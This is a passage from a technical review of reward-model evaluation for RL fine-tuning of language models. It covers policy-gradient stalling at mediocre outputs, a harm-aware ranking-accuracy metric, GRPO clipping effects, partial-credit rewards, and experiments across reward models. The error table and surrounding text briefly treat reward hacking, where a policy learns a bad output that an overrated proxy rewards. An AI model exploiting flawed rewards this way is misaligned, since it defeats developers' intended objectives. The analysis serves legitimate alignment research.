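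*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) discusses this pull as the "gravity well", which other researchers had described in 2020, and notes that the best action can even lose probability. Shang and colleagues add a proof that the delay can be arbitrarily long and the observation that a wrong reward can prevent the delay.

Changing the algorithm can also keep a policy from stalling near a mediocre output. Mei and Osband leave the rewards unchanged and, in the simplest version of their method, ignore every output with a negative advantage. Worse outputs then no longer strengthen the mediocre one, and the policy moves away from it far sooner. Their proofs cover policies with a separate parameter for each action. When situations share parameters, as in a neural network, the method can settle on a suboptimal policy, and they construct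 an example where it does. In a test with a small image-classification network, it still recovered from bad starting points faster than ordinary policy gradient.

### Five kinds of error

Shang and colleagues sort errors by how they affect the growth of ground-truth reward. In the table, "average" means the policy's average proxy reward at the start of training, except for the beneficial error, where it means the average ground-truth reward.

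| Error | Conditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Benign: low score | The proxy reward is below the average, and the output is not the best one | The output attracts no probability, whatever its exact score |
| Benign: rare output | The policy almost never writes the output at the start | Training hardly changes within a fixed time |
| Beneficial: underrated mediocre output | The true reward lies between the average and that of the best output. The output starts out likelier than the best one, and the proxy gives it a low score | The policy moves straight towards the best output |
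| Harmful: reward hacking | The true reward is low, but the proxy reward is higher than the best output's | The policy can end up writing the bad output |
| Harmful: stalling | The true reward is low. The proxy reward lies between the average and the best output's score, and the output starts out likelier than the best one | The policy can get stuck at the bad output for a long time |

A low score is benign because the average, V_P, never falls when training follows the exact gradient. An output that starts below the average therefore stays below it, and its logit keeps falling. The exact score usually has only a small effect on the average. In the example, scoring the bad output −0.5 instead of −1 would make the mediocre logit initially grow 24 times as fast as the best one, instead of 25 times. But if the best output scores below the average, training pushes the policy away from the output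 it should learn, so the condition excludes that output.

Stalling is less familiar than reward hacking, and it can happen even when the proxy scores the best output highest. Take the same three outputs, but suppose the proof with a gap is worthless, with a true reward of −1, while the proxy still gives it 0.8 and correctly ranks the complete proof first. Training depends only on the proxy, so the policy follows the slow path calculated above and mostly writes the proof with a gap for more than 10,000 units of time.

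Ranking accuracy gets these two cases the wrong way round:

| Case | True rewards (best, middle, bad) | Proxy rewards | Pairs ranked correctly | Time until the best output reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underrated mediocre output | 1, 0.8, −1 | 1, −1, −1 | 2 of 3 | about 40 |
| Overrated bad output | 1, −1, −1 | 1, 0.8, −1 | 2 of 2 | over 10,000 |

In the first case, the proxy ties the mediocre output with the bad one, which counts as an incorrect ranking. In the second, the two worthless outputs are equally bad, so they can't form a preference pair, and the proxy ranks every remaining pair correctly. A benchmark with outputs at many levels of quality would catch some overrated bad outputs, because they would outrank something better.

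### The theorem on mediocre outputs

The formal result, Theorem 1, compares two training runs from the same starting policy. One maximises the ground-truth reward. The other maximises a proxy that is identical except that it gives the mediocre output the lowest reward. Let p be the starting probability of the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that getting within a chosen margin of the best possible reward takes

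- at least a constant times p^(−14/13) under the ground-truth reward
- at most another constant times p^(−1) under the proxy.

The first expression grows faster as p shrinks, so for any delay T, however long, there is a p small enough to cause it.

In the proof, while the average reward is below the mediocre output's reward, the mediocre output gains probability and all the others lose it, including the best one. By the time the average nearly equals that reward, the other outputs have a combined probability of only about p^(14/13). The gradient is at most proportional to this probability, because a policy that nearly always writes the same thing learns almost nothing about the alternatives. The policy therefore needs at least about p^(−14/13) units of time to escape the stall. Under the proxy, the mediocre output always has a negative advantage, so the policy never gets stuck there.

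In the worked example, training is far faster under the proxy than under the true reward, even though the starting reward variance is 0.04 under the proxy and 0.69 under the true reward. Low variance at the start therefore can't explain the difference. Under the true reward, the variance drops sharply later, once the policy has settled on the mediocre output.

The theorem's conditions are narrow. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, they require the bad outputs to start with a combined probability between 4% and 8%, and the best output to start below about one in a million. The policy must therefore start out producing the mediocre output about 92% of the time or more. Training still stalls in the worked example, which is outside these limits. This suggests that the conditions are needed for the proof rather than for stalling to occur.

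The constants are also very loose. With the same rewards and a margin of 0.1, the lower bound on the time under the true reward exceeds the upper bound under the proxy only when p is below about 10⁻⁷⁸. Estimating the delay in a particular case therefore requires simulation. In simulations with the same three reward values, Shang and colleagues found that the delay grew as the best output became rarer relative to the mediocre one. They saw similar trends when they estimated the gradient from samples.

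### Similar outputs

The assumption of orthonormal features is probably the theory's weakest point. It means that learning to write one output has no direct effect on the logit of any other. But in a language model, all outputs share the same parameters. Learning to write a proof with a gap will presumably also make the complete proof more likely, since most of the text is the same.

Without the assumption, the rule gains a term for every other output z:

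growth of the logit of y = π(y) × (advantage of y) × ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) × (advantage of z) × ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩.

Here ‖φ(y)‖ is the length of the feature vector. The inner product ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is positive for outputs with similar features, zero for unrelated ones and negative for opposed ones. Suppose that all the vectors in the worked example still have length 1, and that only the best and mediocre outputs are related. Under the true rewards, their logits begin to change at these rates:

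| Inner product of best and mediocre | Best | Mediocre |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.168 | 0.358 |
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.365 |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.372 |

Most of the best output's growth comes from the mediocre output when their inner product is 0.5, but the mediocre output reduces that growth when the inner product is −0.5.

Shang and colleagues prove that a negative inner product can lengthen the delay further. For some starting policies, the average ground-truth reward never reaches the mediocre output's reward, although other parameter values would make the policy produce the best output almost every time.

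A positive inner product can reverse the advice. Shang and colleagues show that the mediocre output doesn't slow training when the inner product is larger than the squared length of its vector and smaller than that of the best output's. The time needed under the true reward is then at most proportional to 1/p. If the two outputs are similar enough, giving the mediocre one a low score is harmful, because every push against it also pushes against the best output. For example, with true rewards of 1 and 0.8 and a policy that starts at 92% on the mediocre output, the low score would keep the average ground-truth reward below about 0.82 forever. By the same reasoning, a middling score for a worthless output is beneficial if that output is similar enough to the best one.

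The same wrong score can therefore help or harm depending on the policy's features, which a benchmark doesn't record. The theory also holds these features fixed, whereas those of a real language model change during training.

### How rare a harmless mistake must be

The condition for rare outputs applies to the total starting probability of all the outputs with wrong scores. Let Δ be the largest reward error among them, B the length of the longest feature vector, and T the training time. Proposition 2 states that if this total is at most

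2ε / ( Δ × e^(10B²T) ),

then the policy trained on the proxy stays within ε of the policy trained on the true reward until time T. "Within ε" means that the two policies' probabilities for any set of outputs differ by at most ε. With B = 1, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limits are:

| Training time T | Largest total probability of the misjudged outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 in 10 million |
| 2 | 4 in 100 billion |
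| 40 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁵ |

The worked example takes forty units of time with the helpful proxy. The limit shrinks so fast because the proof assumes the worst case at every step, where the rare outputs gain probability as fast as is mathematically possible and any small difference between the two policies keeps growing. Errors on much more common outputs may be harmless in practice, but the proposition doesn't guarantee it.

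A single long answer can be rare enough for the proposition to apply. If a language model gives each of 300 tokens a 50% chance, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰. But reward models rarely mis-score just one answer. A reward model that overrates bullet points mis-scores every answer containing them, and together those answers may make up half of the policy's output. The proposition therefore applies much better to isolated errors than to systematic biases.

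A wrong score on a rare output is benign up to time T, even if that output is the best one. After T the error can do harm, because if the proxy has marked down a rare best output, longer training will never find it.

### PPO and GRPO don't always follow the gradient

Shang and colleagues analyse the exact gradient, and they trained most of their language models with RLOO, which estimates that gradient without bias. PPO and GRPO add two steps that can change the direction of the update. The first is clipping, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes for GRPO. The algorithm computes the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability under the policy that generated the answer. In an above-average answer, it stops raising a token's probability once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and in a below-average answer, it stops lowering the probability once the ratio drops below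 1 − ε. The second step, which GRPO uses, is division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested whether training methods depart from the true gradient by giving answers random rewards. All policies are then equally good, so the true gradient is zero on average and performance should stay flat. When they trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH problems, performance stayed flat with RLOO and a related method called REBEL but changed considerably with PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model under one random seed and made it worse under another. On a simpler problem with two options that were equally good on average, GRPO drifted towards whichever option the policy had favoured at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not.

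*Spurious Rewards* reports the same kind of drift in language models. Qwen2.5-Math models often write their solutions in the style of Python code without running it. Meaningless rewards raised the share of such solutions from 65% to over 90%, and scores rose too, because these models do better when they write this way. The same rewards often did not improve the scores of Llama and OLMo models.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* instead attributes the rising scores to memorisation, since Qwen2.5 was probably trained on some of the test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards led to steady improvement. This casts doubt on the size of the gains, but memorisation can't explain the drift in the two-option problem, where there is nothing to memorise. The two explanations could both be right if GRPO strengthens the policy's existing tendencies, including a tendency to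 recall answers.

A drift towards what the policy already writes would make common mediocre outputs even more attractive than the theory predicts. But GRPO doesn't always cause this drift. If developers make only one update per batch of answers, all the ratios equal one and clipping does nothing. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calculates that with small enough steps, clipping doesn't change the main direction of training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds in simulations of GRPO without clipping that meaningless rewards can make a policy's outputs more varied if the policy starts out heavily skewed towards one output.

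Dividing by the standard deviation has a separate effect. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that, with right-or-wrong rewards, it gives each correct answer a weight of √(wrong answers / correct answers). A single correct answer among 16 gets a weight of 3.9, while each of 15 correct answers gets 0.26. In the worked example, the division leaves the 25-to-1 ratio between the mediocre and best logits unchanged, because it scales both by the same factor, but it enlarges the updates once the policy has settled on the mediocre output and the rewards hardly vary. With very large groups of answers, the time until the best output reaches 90% would fall from over 10,000 units to a few hundred, but it would take only about 16 with the mistaken proxy.

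### Partial credit

Developers face a version of this problem whenever a task has several requirements. If a program must pass ten tests, they can give a reward for each test it passes or only for passing all ten. Partial credit gives a middling score to programs that aren't good enough, which is the condition under which training can stall.

This could happen with a hypothetical policy that meets an easy requirement half the time and, independently, a hard one 2% of the time. It meets both 1% of the time and only the easy one 49% of the time. If each requirement earns 0.5, the average reward is 0.26. If each combination is treated as one output, the logit for "easy only" first grows at 0.49 × (0.5 − 0.26) ≈ 0.118, about 16 times as fast as the logit for "both", which grows at 0.01 × (1 − 0.26) = 0.0074. If only meeting both requirements earns a reward, the logit for "both" is the only one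 that grows.

Shang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with GRPO. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and added two constraints from IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, such as requiring the response to start with a verb. Every prompt in a dataset had the same two. They trained the model once with a reward of 0.5 for each constraint the response met, and once with a reward of 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

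When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When it met the two about equally often, both kinds of reward tended to work well. The stall therefore occurs in a real language model trained with GRPO, despite the theory's simplifications. But starting rates alone don't determine the outcome. For some pairs of constraints with very different rates, the model learned both quickly with partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

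Partial credit is most useful when the policy almost never succeeds completely. With exact gradients, an all-or-nothing reward provides some signal however rare success is, but real training needs at least one success among the sampled answers. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time, 15% of groups of 16 answers include a success. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 0.16% do. GRPO learns nothing from groups without a success, because all their answers get the same reward.

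Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied an extreme case. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots, in a notation they had invented for the purpose. On one family of puzzles the model failed every time, even with 128 attempts per puzzle. They tried three rewards:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Only for passing all tests | No progress |
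| For the share of tests passed | Early progress that levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing all tests |
| For the share of tests passed, then only for passing all tests | Under 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

Partial credit by itself stalled, as the theory predicts, but it first got the policy to produce occasional complete solutions. The all-or-nothing reward could then reinforce these after the switch. Each training step used 768 programs, so a success rate of 0.01% would produce one complete solution every 13 steps, and a rate of 0.5% about four per step.

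Training on other puzzles first could replace the partial credit, but only some kinds worked. Puzzles about recognising patterns prepared the model for the target family, which is also about patterns, while puzzles about treating colours as binary numbers did not, although they were about equally difficult. This fits the idea that learning one output helps with another only if the two are similar, but the researchers didn't measure similarity inside the model.

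On a harder family, the warm-up also failed. The share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and no program passed every test.

The two studies' advice conflicts when success is rare but not absent. Shang and colleagues suggest that rewarding only complete success may work better in this case, provided that partial success is noticeably more common. Sun and colleagues found that a brief warm-up with partial credit still made training faster and smoother. The short warm-up may explain the difference, since it gives the policy less opportunity to settle on a partial solution.

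## Judging incorrect rankings without the ground truth

A developer has the preference labels, the reward model's scores and the policy, but can't determine from these which incorrect rankings will harm training, even if every label is right.

Suppose a reward model gives both answers in a preference pair the same low score, which counts as an incorrect ranking. The policy can also write a third answer, which is missing from the benchmark and which the reward model scores correctly. Two sets of invented true rewards fit this description:

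| Answer | Starting probability | Proxy reward | True reward, case 1 | True reward, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 29% | −1.0 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Dispreferred | 70% | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Third answer | 1% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both answers in the pair score below the policy's average proxy reward of −0.98, so training on the proxy moves the policy towards the third answer in either case.

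In case 1 the preferred answer is mediocre, and the error helps. This case uses the earlier example of the proof with a gap, but with all reward differences reduced by 10%. The policy takes about 45 units of time to reach a 90% chance of writing the best answer under the proxy, compared with more than 10,000 under the true rewards.

In case 2, the preferred answer is the best one available, and the error does harm. Training on the true rewards would bring the policy to this answer within a few units of time, but training on the proxy moves the policy away from it, and the true reward ends up at 0.8 instead of 1.

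The label, the proxy scores, the policy's average and the probability of every answer are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only these quantities can distinguish the harmful error from the helpful one.

Skalse and colleagues (2022) point out that this kind of ambiguity in reward learning is not a problem if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. But here the two candidates lead to opposite judgments of the same error.

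One more label, comparing the preferred answer with the third one, would settle this example. Someone would first have to find the third answer, which the policy writes once in a hundred attempts. But even knowing the complete order of the answers doesn't always settle whether an error is harmful, because that also depends on the sizes of the rewards and how long training lasts.

After 20 units of time in case 1, a policy trained on the true rewards has an average true reward of about 0.6, because it nearly always writes the preferred answer. A policy trained on the proxy is still at about −0.4. The error therefore hurts a developer who stops training then, but helps one who continues well past 45 units. If the preferred answer had a true reward of −0.9 instead of 0.62, the three answers would still be in the same order, but the error would hardly matter at any point in training.

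The best choice of reward model can depend on training time in real experiments too. In the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, a policy trained with a fine-tuned judge reached a gold rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of the judge was at 542.

### Harm-aware ranking accuracy

Shang and colleagues set themselves a more modest goal, which is to identify some incorrect rankings that are unlikely to do harm. If all the dispreferred answers in an example score below the policy's average, training is unlikely to push the policy towards any of them, even if the preferred answer scores lower still. Harm-aware ranking accuracy (HAcc) forgives these errors:

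HAcc(r_P; S) = (1/|S|) × Σ 𝟙{ max over k of r_P(x, y_k⁻) < max( r_P(x, y⁺), V̄_P(x) ) }.

V̄_P(x) is an estimate of the policy's average proxy reward on the prompt x. Every dispreferred answer must score below the preferred answer or the policy's average, whichever is higher.

Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.1 and the only other answer scores 0.3. If the policy's average score is 0.5, the condition 0.3 < 0.5 holds, so HAcc does not count the error. Training on these scores would tend to make both answers less likely. If the policy's average score is 0.2, the condition 0.3 < 0.2 is false, so HAcc counts the error. Training would tend to make the worse answer more likely and the better one less likely.

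Through the policy's average, HAcc depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, as policy gradient does.

The average has to be estimated from samples. Shang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt, which gives the estimate a standard error of about a third of the scores' standard deviation. An answer that scores close to the true average can therefore fall on the wrong side of the estimate by chance.

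### Two consequences of the formula

The larger of two numbers is never smaller than either of them, so every example that passes the test for ranking accuracy also passes the test for HAcc. HAcc is therefore at least as high as ranking accuracy for any reward model, policy and benchmark.

HAcc can therefore remove a penalty but never add one. The earlier proxy that made training stall at a worthless output ranked every pair correctly, so it gets a perfect score on HAcc as well as on ranking accuracy.

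The second consequence is that a reward model has an HAcc of 100% if it scores every benchmark answer below the policy's average, even if it ranks every pair incorrectly. For example, a reward model could give 1 to anything in the policy's own style and less than 0 to everything else. If other language models wrote the benchmark answers, its HAcc would be 100%. But all the policy's own answers would get the same score, so the reward variance would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

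No serious reward model behaves like that, but a milder version of the problem appears whenever the policy writes better answers than the benchmark contains. Its average score then lies above most of the benchmark answers, and HAcc forgives most mistakes about them. In the experiments of Shang and colleagues, the share of incorrect rankings that HAcc forgave varied enormously with the policy:

| Policy | Incorrect rankings forgiven |
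|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 20% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 11% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3% |

This is probably because the first policy is a finished chat model whose answers compare well with those in the dataset, while the last is a base model not yet trained for conversation, so almost any proper answer scores above its average. If developers keep a benchmark fixed while their policies improve, HAcc should approach 100% for every reward model and stop distinguishing between them.

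HAcc also doesn't penalize some harmful errors. Both answers in the opening example score −1, below the policy's average of −0.98, so HAcc doesn't penalize the error in case 2 as well as in case 1. The metric can't include the theory's exception for the best available answer, because nobody knows whether the preferred answer is the best one.

### Weighting by probability

The theory also treats errors on sufficiently rare outputs as benign. To reflect this, Shang and colleagues define weighted versions of both metrics, Acc-W and HAcc-W, in which an example counts for more if the policy is more likely to write its answers. The weight of an example is

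π̄(y⁺) × π̄(y₁⁻) × … × π̄(y_K⁻) / Z, with π̄(y) = π(y)^(1/|y|).

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. π̄(y) is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Shang and colleagues use it instead of the probability of the whole answer to keep the calculation numerically stable and avoid a bias against long answers.

This makes the weighting far weaker than the theory suggests. For example, if two answers are 300 tokens each, with typical token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the policy is about 10⁶⁶ times as likely to write the first as the second, but the formula uses a ratio of only 1.7.

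Using the full probabilities wouldn't work either, since a single example could receive nearly all the weight. More fundamentally, almost any long answer by another model is so improbable under the policy that, if the theory is taken literally, errors on it would be harmless. A benchmark is informative only because a reward model's mistakes on the benchmark's answers resemble those it will make on the policy's answers, and the probability of the exact text measures that resemblance poorly.

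### The test with 13 reward models

Shang and colleagues tested the four metrics on the four policies in the table above. They trained each policy with RLOO against each of 13 public reward models three times, for a total of 156 runs. They took the prompts from UltraFeedback and used ArmoRM as the ground truth, both to relabel the preference pairs and to grade the trained policies. To make the reward models comparable, they standardised the rewards within each training batch.

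They computed every metric for the untrained policy, on 500 of the training prompts. They then compared the metrics in two ways. One was the Spearman correlation between a reward model's score on the metric and the gain in ground-truth reward it produced. The other was selection regret, which measures what a developer loses by choosing the reward model with the highest score:

regret = 100 × (R_best − R_chosen) / R_best.

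R_best is the largest gain from any of the reward models, and R_chosen is the gain from the chosen one. The regret is 0% if the metric picks the best reward model and 50% if it picks one with half the best gain. It can exceed 100% if the chosen reward model makes the policy worse.

Calculated from the printed results, the correlations are as follows, with the regret in brackets:

| Policy | Acc | Acc-W | HAcc | HAcc-W |
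|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 (26%) | 0.10 (26%) | 0.29 (0%) | 0.30 (0%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 (18%) | 0.02 (18%) | 0.40 (0%) | 0.34 (0%) |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 (16%) | −0.07 (16%) | −0.18 (22%) | 0.12 (16%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 (3%) | 0.29 (3%) | 0.34 (3%) | 0.29 (3%) |

HAcc clearly did better than ranking accuracy on the two Llama policies. On OLMo, its correlation was slightly better but its regret was worse. On Qwen, the two metrics were practically identical because HAcc counted all but four of the 1,165 errors.

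Weighting helped in some cases and hurt in others. Shang and colleagues conclude that errors on improbable outputs are not a main reason why accuracy is only weakly linked to results. That may be true, but the weighting was too mild to test it well.

They report that all the correlations are below 0.4 and describe robust evaluation of reward models as an open problem. For two of the policies, picking the reward model with the highest ranking accuracy did no better than picking one of the 13 at random. The most accurate model gave a regret of 26% for the larger Llama policy and 16% for OLMo, while a random pick would have averaged 25% and 14%.

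### How firm the advantage is

The drop in regret to 0% depends on only a few prompts. For both Llama policies, the best reward model was GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. Ranking accuracy put it second, behind OffsetBias, and HAcc reversed the two. On the larger Llama policy, GRM led in HAcc by 0.930 to 0.926, a difference of two prompts out of 500. On the smaller one, it led by four prompts. HAcc made the same swap for OLMo, by a single prompt, but that swap was wrong and raised the regret from 16% to 22%.

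The correlations are also uncertain because each is based on only 13 reward models. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, and the interval for −0.11 runs from about −0.6 to 0.5.

None of the metrics predicted the worst outcome. Training the smaller Llama policy with the reward model InternLM2-1.8B lowered the policy's ground-truth reward by 1.945, while the other 12 reward models raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. Choosing InternLM2-1.8B would have meant a regret of more than 500%, yet it came sixth in ranking accuracy and about eighth in HAcc. The Qwen policy also got much worse with this reward model. The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the results, so the size of such a drop doesn't affect it.

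### Other judges and other data

Shang and colleagues repeated the comparison with several changes. For the smaller Llama policy only, they tried another gold model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and another set of training prompts, WildChat-IF. They also had a GPT model compare each trained policy's answers with those of the untrained one. Finally, they kept the original training results but computed the metrics on RewardBench 2, without its Ties domain and with ArmoRM's labels.

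The printed results give these correlations:

| Check | Policy | Ranking accuracy | HAcc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork as gold model | Llama 1B | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| WildChat-IF prompts | Llama 1B | −0.26 | −0.15 |
| GPT judge | Llama 3B | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| GPT judge | Llama 1B | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| GPT judge | OLMo 1B | −0.24 | −0.22 |
| GPT judge | Qwen 1.7B | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Metrics from RewardBench 2 | Llama 3B | −0.24 | −0.07 |
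| Metrics from RewardBench 2 | Llama 1B | −0.40 | −0.36 |
| Metrics from RewardBench 2 | OLMo 1B | −0.89 | −0.92 |
| Metrics from RewardBench 2 | Qwen 1.7B | 0.18 | 0.18 |

HAcc matches or beats ranking accuracy in nine of the ten rows, which supports the claim that it usually does better. But most of the gains are small, and much of the evidence for HAcc comes from one policy, the smaller Llama, which has the only gain above 0.2 and also had by far the largest gain in the main experiment.

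The high correlations in the first row are probably due largely to the choice of gold model. Five of the reward models belong to the same Skywork-Reward-V2 series as the gold model. They ranked in the top five both in HAcc and in the gains they produced, as one would expect if they score responses similarly to the gold model. Among the other eight, the correlations drop to 0.51 for ranking accuracy and 0.67 for HAcc.

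In the GPT judge's comparisons, the smaller Llama policy trained with the InternLM2-1.8B reward model won only 0.9% of the time against its own untrained version, so the collapse is not just an artifact of ArmoRM.

On data from RewardBench 2, both metrics predicted much less. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the benchmark's prompts and the training prompts, and recommend testing reward models on prompts close to those used in training. Their explanation fits the weak correlations, but it's less clear why the correlation for OLMo was so strongly negative. At −0.89 across 13 reward models, it is very unlikely to be chance. The most accurate reward model on this data, which Malik and colleagues had trained themselves, produced the smallest gain for OLMo.

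### A different score for every policy

Because HAcc uses the policy's average, a reward model has a separate score for each policy. The extra computation is modest. For 500 prompts it takes 5,000 sampled answers, compared with about 78,000 generated in a single training run in the experiment, and every reward model under test can score the same 5,000.

The larger drawback is that no single leaderboard can list the results. A benchmark's maintainers could publish HAcc for a few popular policies, but a developer with a different policy would have to recompute it. Even for one policy, the score applies only to the start of training. The average proxy reward rises during training, so the same reward model, with the same mistakes on the same benchmark, would get a higher HAcc later.

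Shang and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, and their results support them. InternLM2-1.8B was the best of the 13 reward models for OLMo and the worst for each of the other three policies. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was the best for those three and came eleventh for OLMo. Any single ranking would therefore have been badly wrong for at least one of the four policies. HAcc didn't solve this problem, though, since it also ranked GRM-Llama-3.2-3B above InternLM2-1.8B for OLMo.

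### Flat rewards and errors that add up

HAcc checks only whether benchmark answers score above or below the policy's average, so it can miss a reward model that barely distinguishes among the policy's own answers. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge with this fault, an 8-billion-parameter model that had high accuracy on a fixed set of answers but gave nearly constant rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave more varied rewards and produced the best policy in the comparison. The evidence on variation comes from only eight groups of four answers for each judge, but it is consistent with the theory of reward variance. The paper argues for choosing judges by the quality of the policies they produce.

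HAcc also adds up errors prompt by prompt, as ranking accuracy does, but a language model learns from many prompts with one set of parameters. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies how errors on different prompts combine when training treats the policy's most common answer to each problem as correct, even though it is sometimes wrong. The paper argues that a wrong label matters only if the errors across a batch push the parameters in a shared direction. In its measurements, the errors mostly didn't, because they were sparse and specific to single prompts.

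If that is right, two reward models with the same HAcc can affect training very differently. Suppose each misranks 5% of pairs, but one makes scattered mistakes while the other always errs in favour of the longer answer. The scattered mistakes will largely cancel out, while the second model's mistakes will all push the policy towards longer answers. Detecting this difference with a benchmark requires examining what the misranked pairs have in common.

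However, the errors do not cancel completely. Over the nine training steps the paper measured, they accumulated slightly faster than a random walk would. The training runs used only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with two runs per reward.

### Spending a few ground-truth checks

In some tasks the ground truth is available but slow to obtain. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to shop online in a simulator. The simulator is a language model that also predicts whether each purchase meets the customer's requirements. Running the same actions in WebShop, the actual shopping program, gives the correct verdict but takes longer, so the researchers asked which of the simulator's verdicts are worth checking.

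They judge an error by how much it changes the advantages in GRPO, which compares eight attempts at the same task. By this measure, one mistake can do more damage than eight. Suppose all eight attempts fail. If the simulator marks them all as successes, every advantage is zero, just as it would be with the correct verdicts. If it marks only one as a success, that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4, when all of them should be zero.

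Harmless errors were rare in WebShop. The researchers replayed 9,216 attempts and found at least one wrong verdict in 434 groups. Correcting the verdicts changed the advantages in 422 of them. But in another set of tasks, where agents use software tools, a program and a language-model judge disagreed on 1,147 of 1,152 verdicts, and 139 of the 144 groups still had zero advantages under both. For most groups, it therefore made no difference which grader trained the policy, even though their low agreement would imply that one of them was almost useless.

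The researchers then trained agents with a budget that allowed them to check a quarter of the groups. A simple text classifier estimated how likely each attempt was to succeed, and from this they calculated which groups' advantages a check would probably change most. They compared three ways of choosing the groups:

| Groups to check | Success on 200 test tasks | Success on 500 development tasks |
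|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.5% | 55.0% |
| Most likely errors | 59.5% | 58.2% |
| Largest expected change in advantages | 61.0% | 62.0% |

The lead over random checks is large, but the lead over checking the most likely errors is only three tasks in the first column and 19 in the second. Each figure comes from a single training run.

In another of their experiments, the agent reached 60.5% when they corrected only the simulator's false successes, in a random half of the groups, and 55.0% when they also corrected its false failures. Leaving some false failures uncorrected may have helped, but the difference is 11 tasks out of 200, again from single runs, so it could easily be chance.

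For chatbots there is no program to run, but developers could apply the same principle to human judgement. People could judge the policy's own answers instead of a fixed set from other models, starting with the policy answers where a different verdict would change the update most. This would also reveal errors on the policy's answers, which neither ranking accuracy nor HAcc measures directly.

### Labels that measure size

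Even those judgements would leave the sizes of the rewards unknown if people only picked the better of two answers. Shang and colleagues suspect that this limits how good any metric based on rankings alone can be.

Willingness-to-pay labels would supply some of the missing information. An ordinary preference dataset records one win per comparison, however much the labeller values the improvement. In one of the more than 25,000 judgements collected for *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, the worse answer to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message, and the labeller valued the improvement at 6.34. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family", one a little more formally, and the labeller valued the improvement at 0.13.

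Misranking the first pair is a much larger mistake than misranking the second, so these valuations could at least separate serious errors from near-ties. But the harm also depends on how the preferred answer compares with what the policy usually writes. To find that out, labellers would have to value benchmark answers against samples from the policy, and do so again for each new policy.
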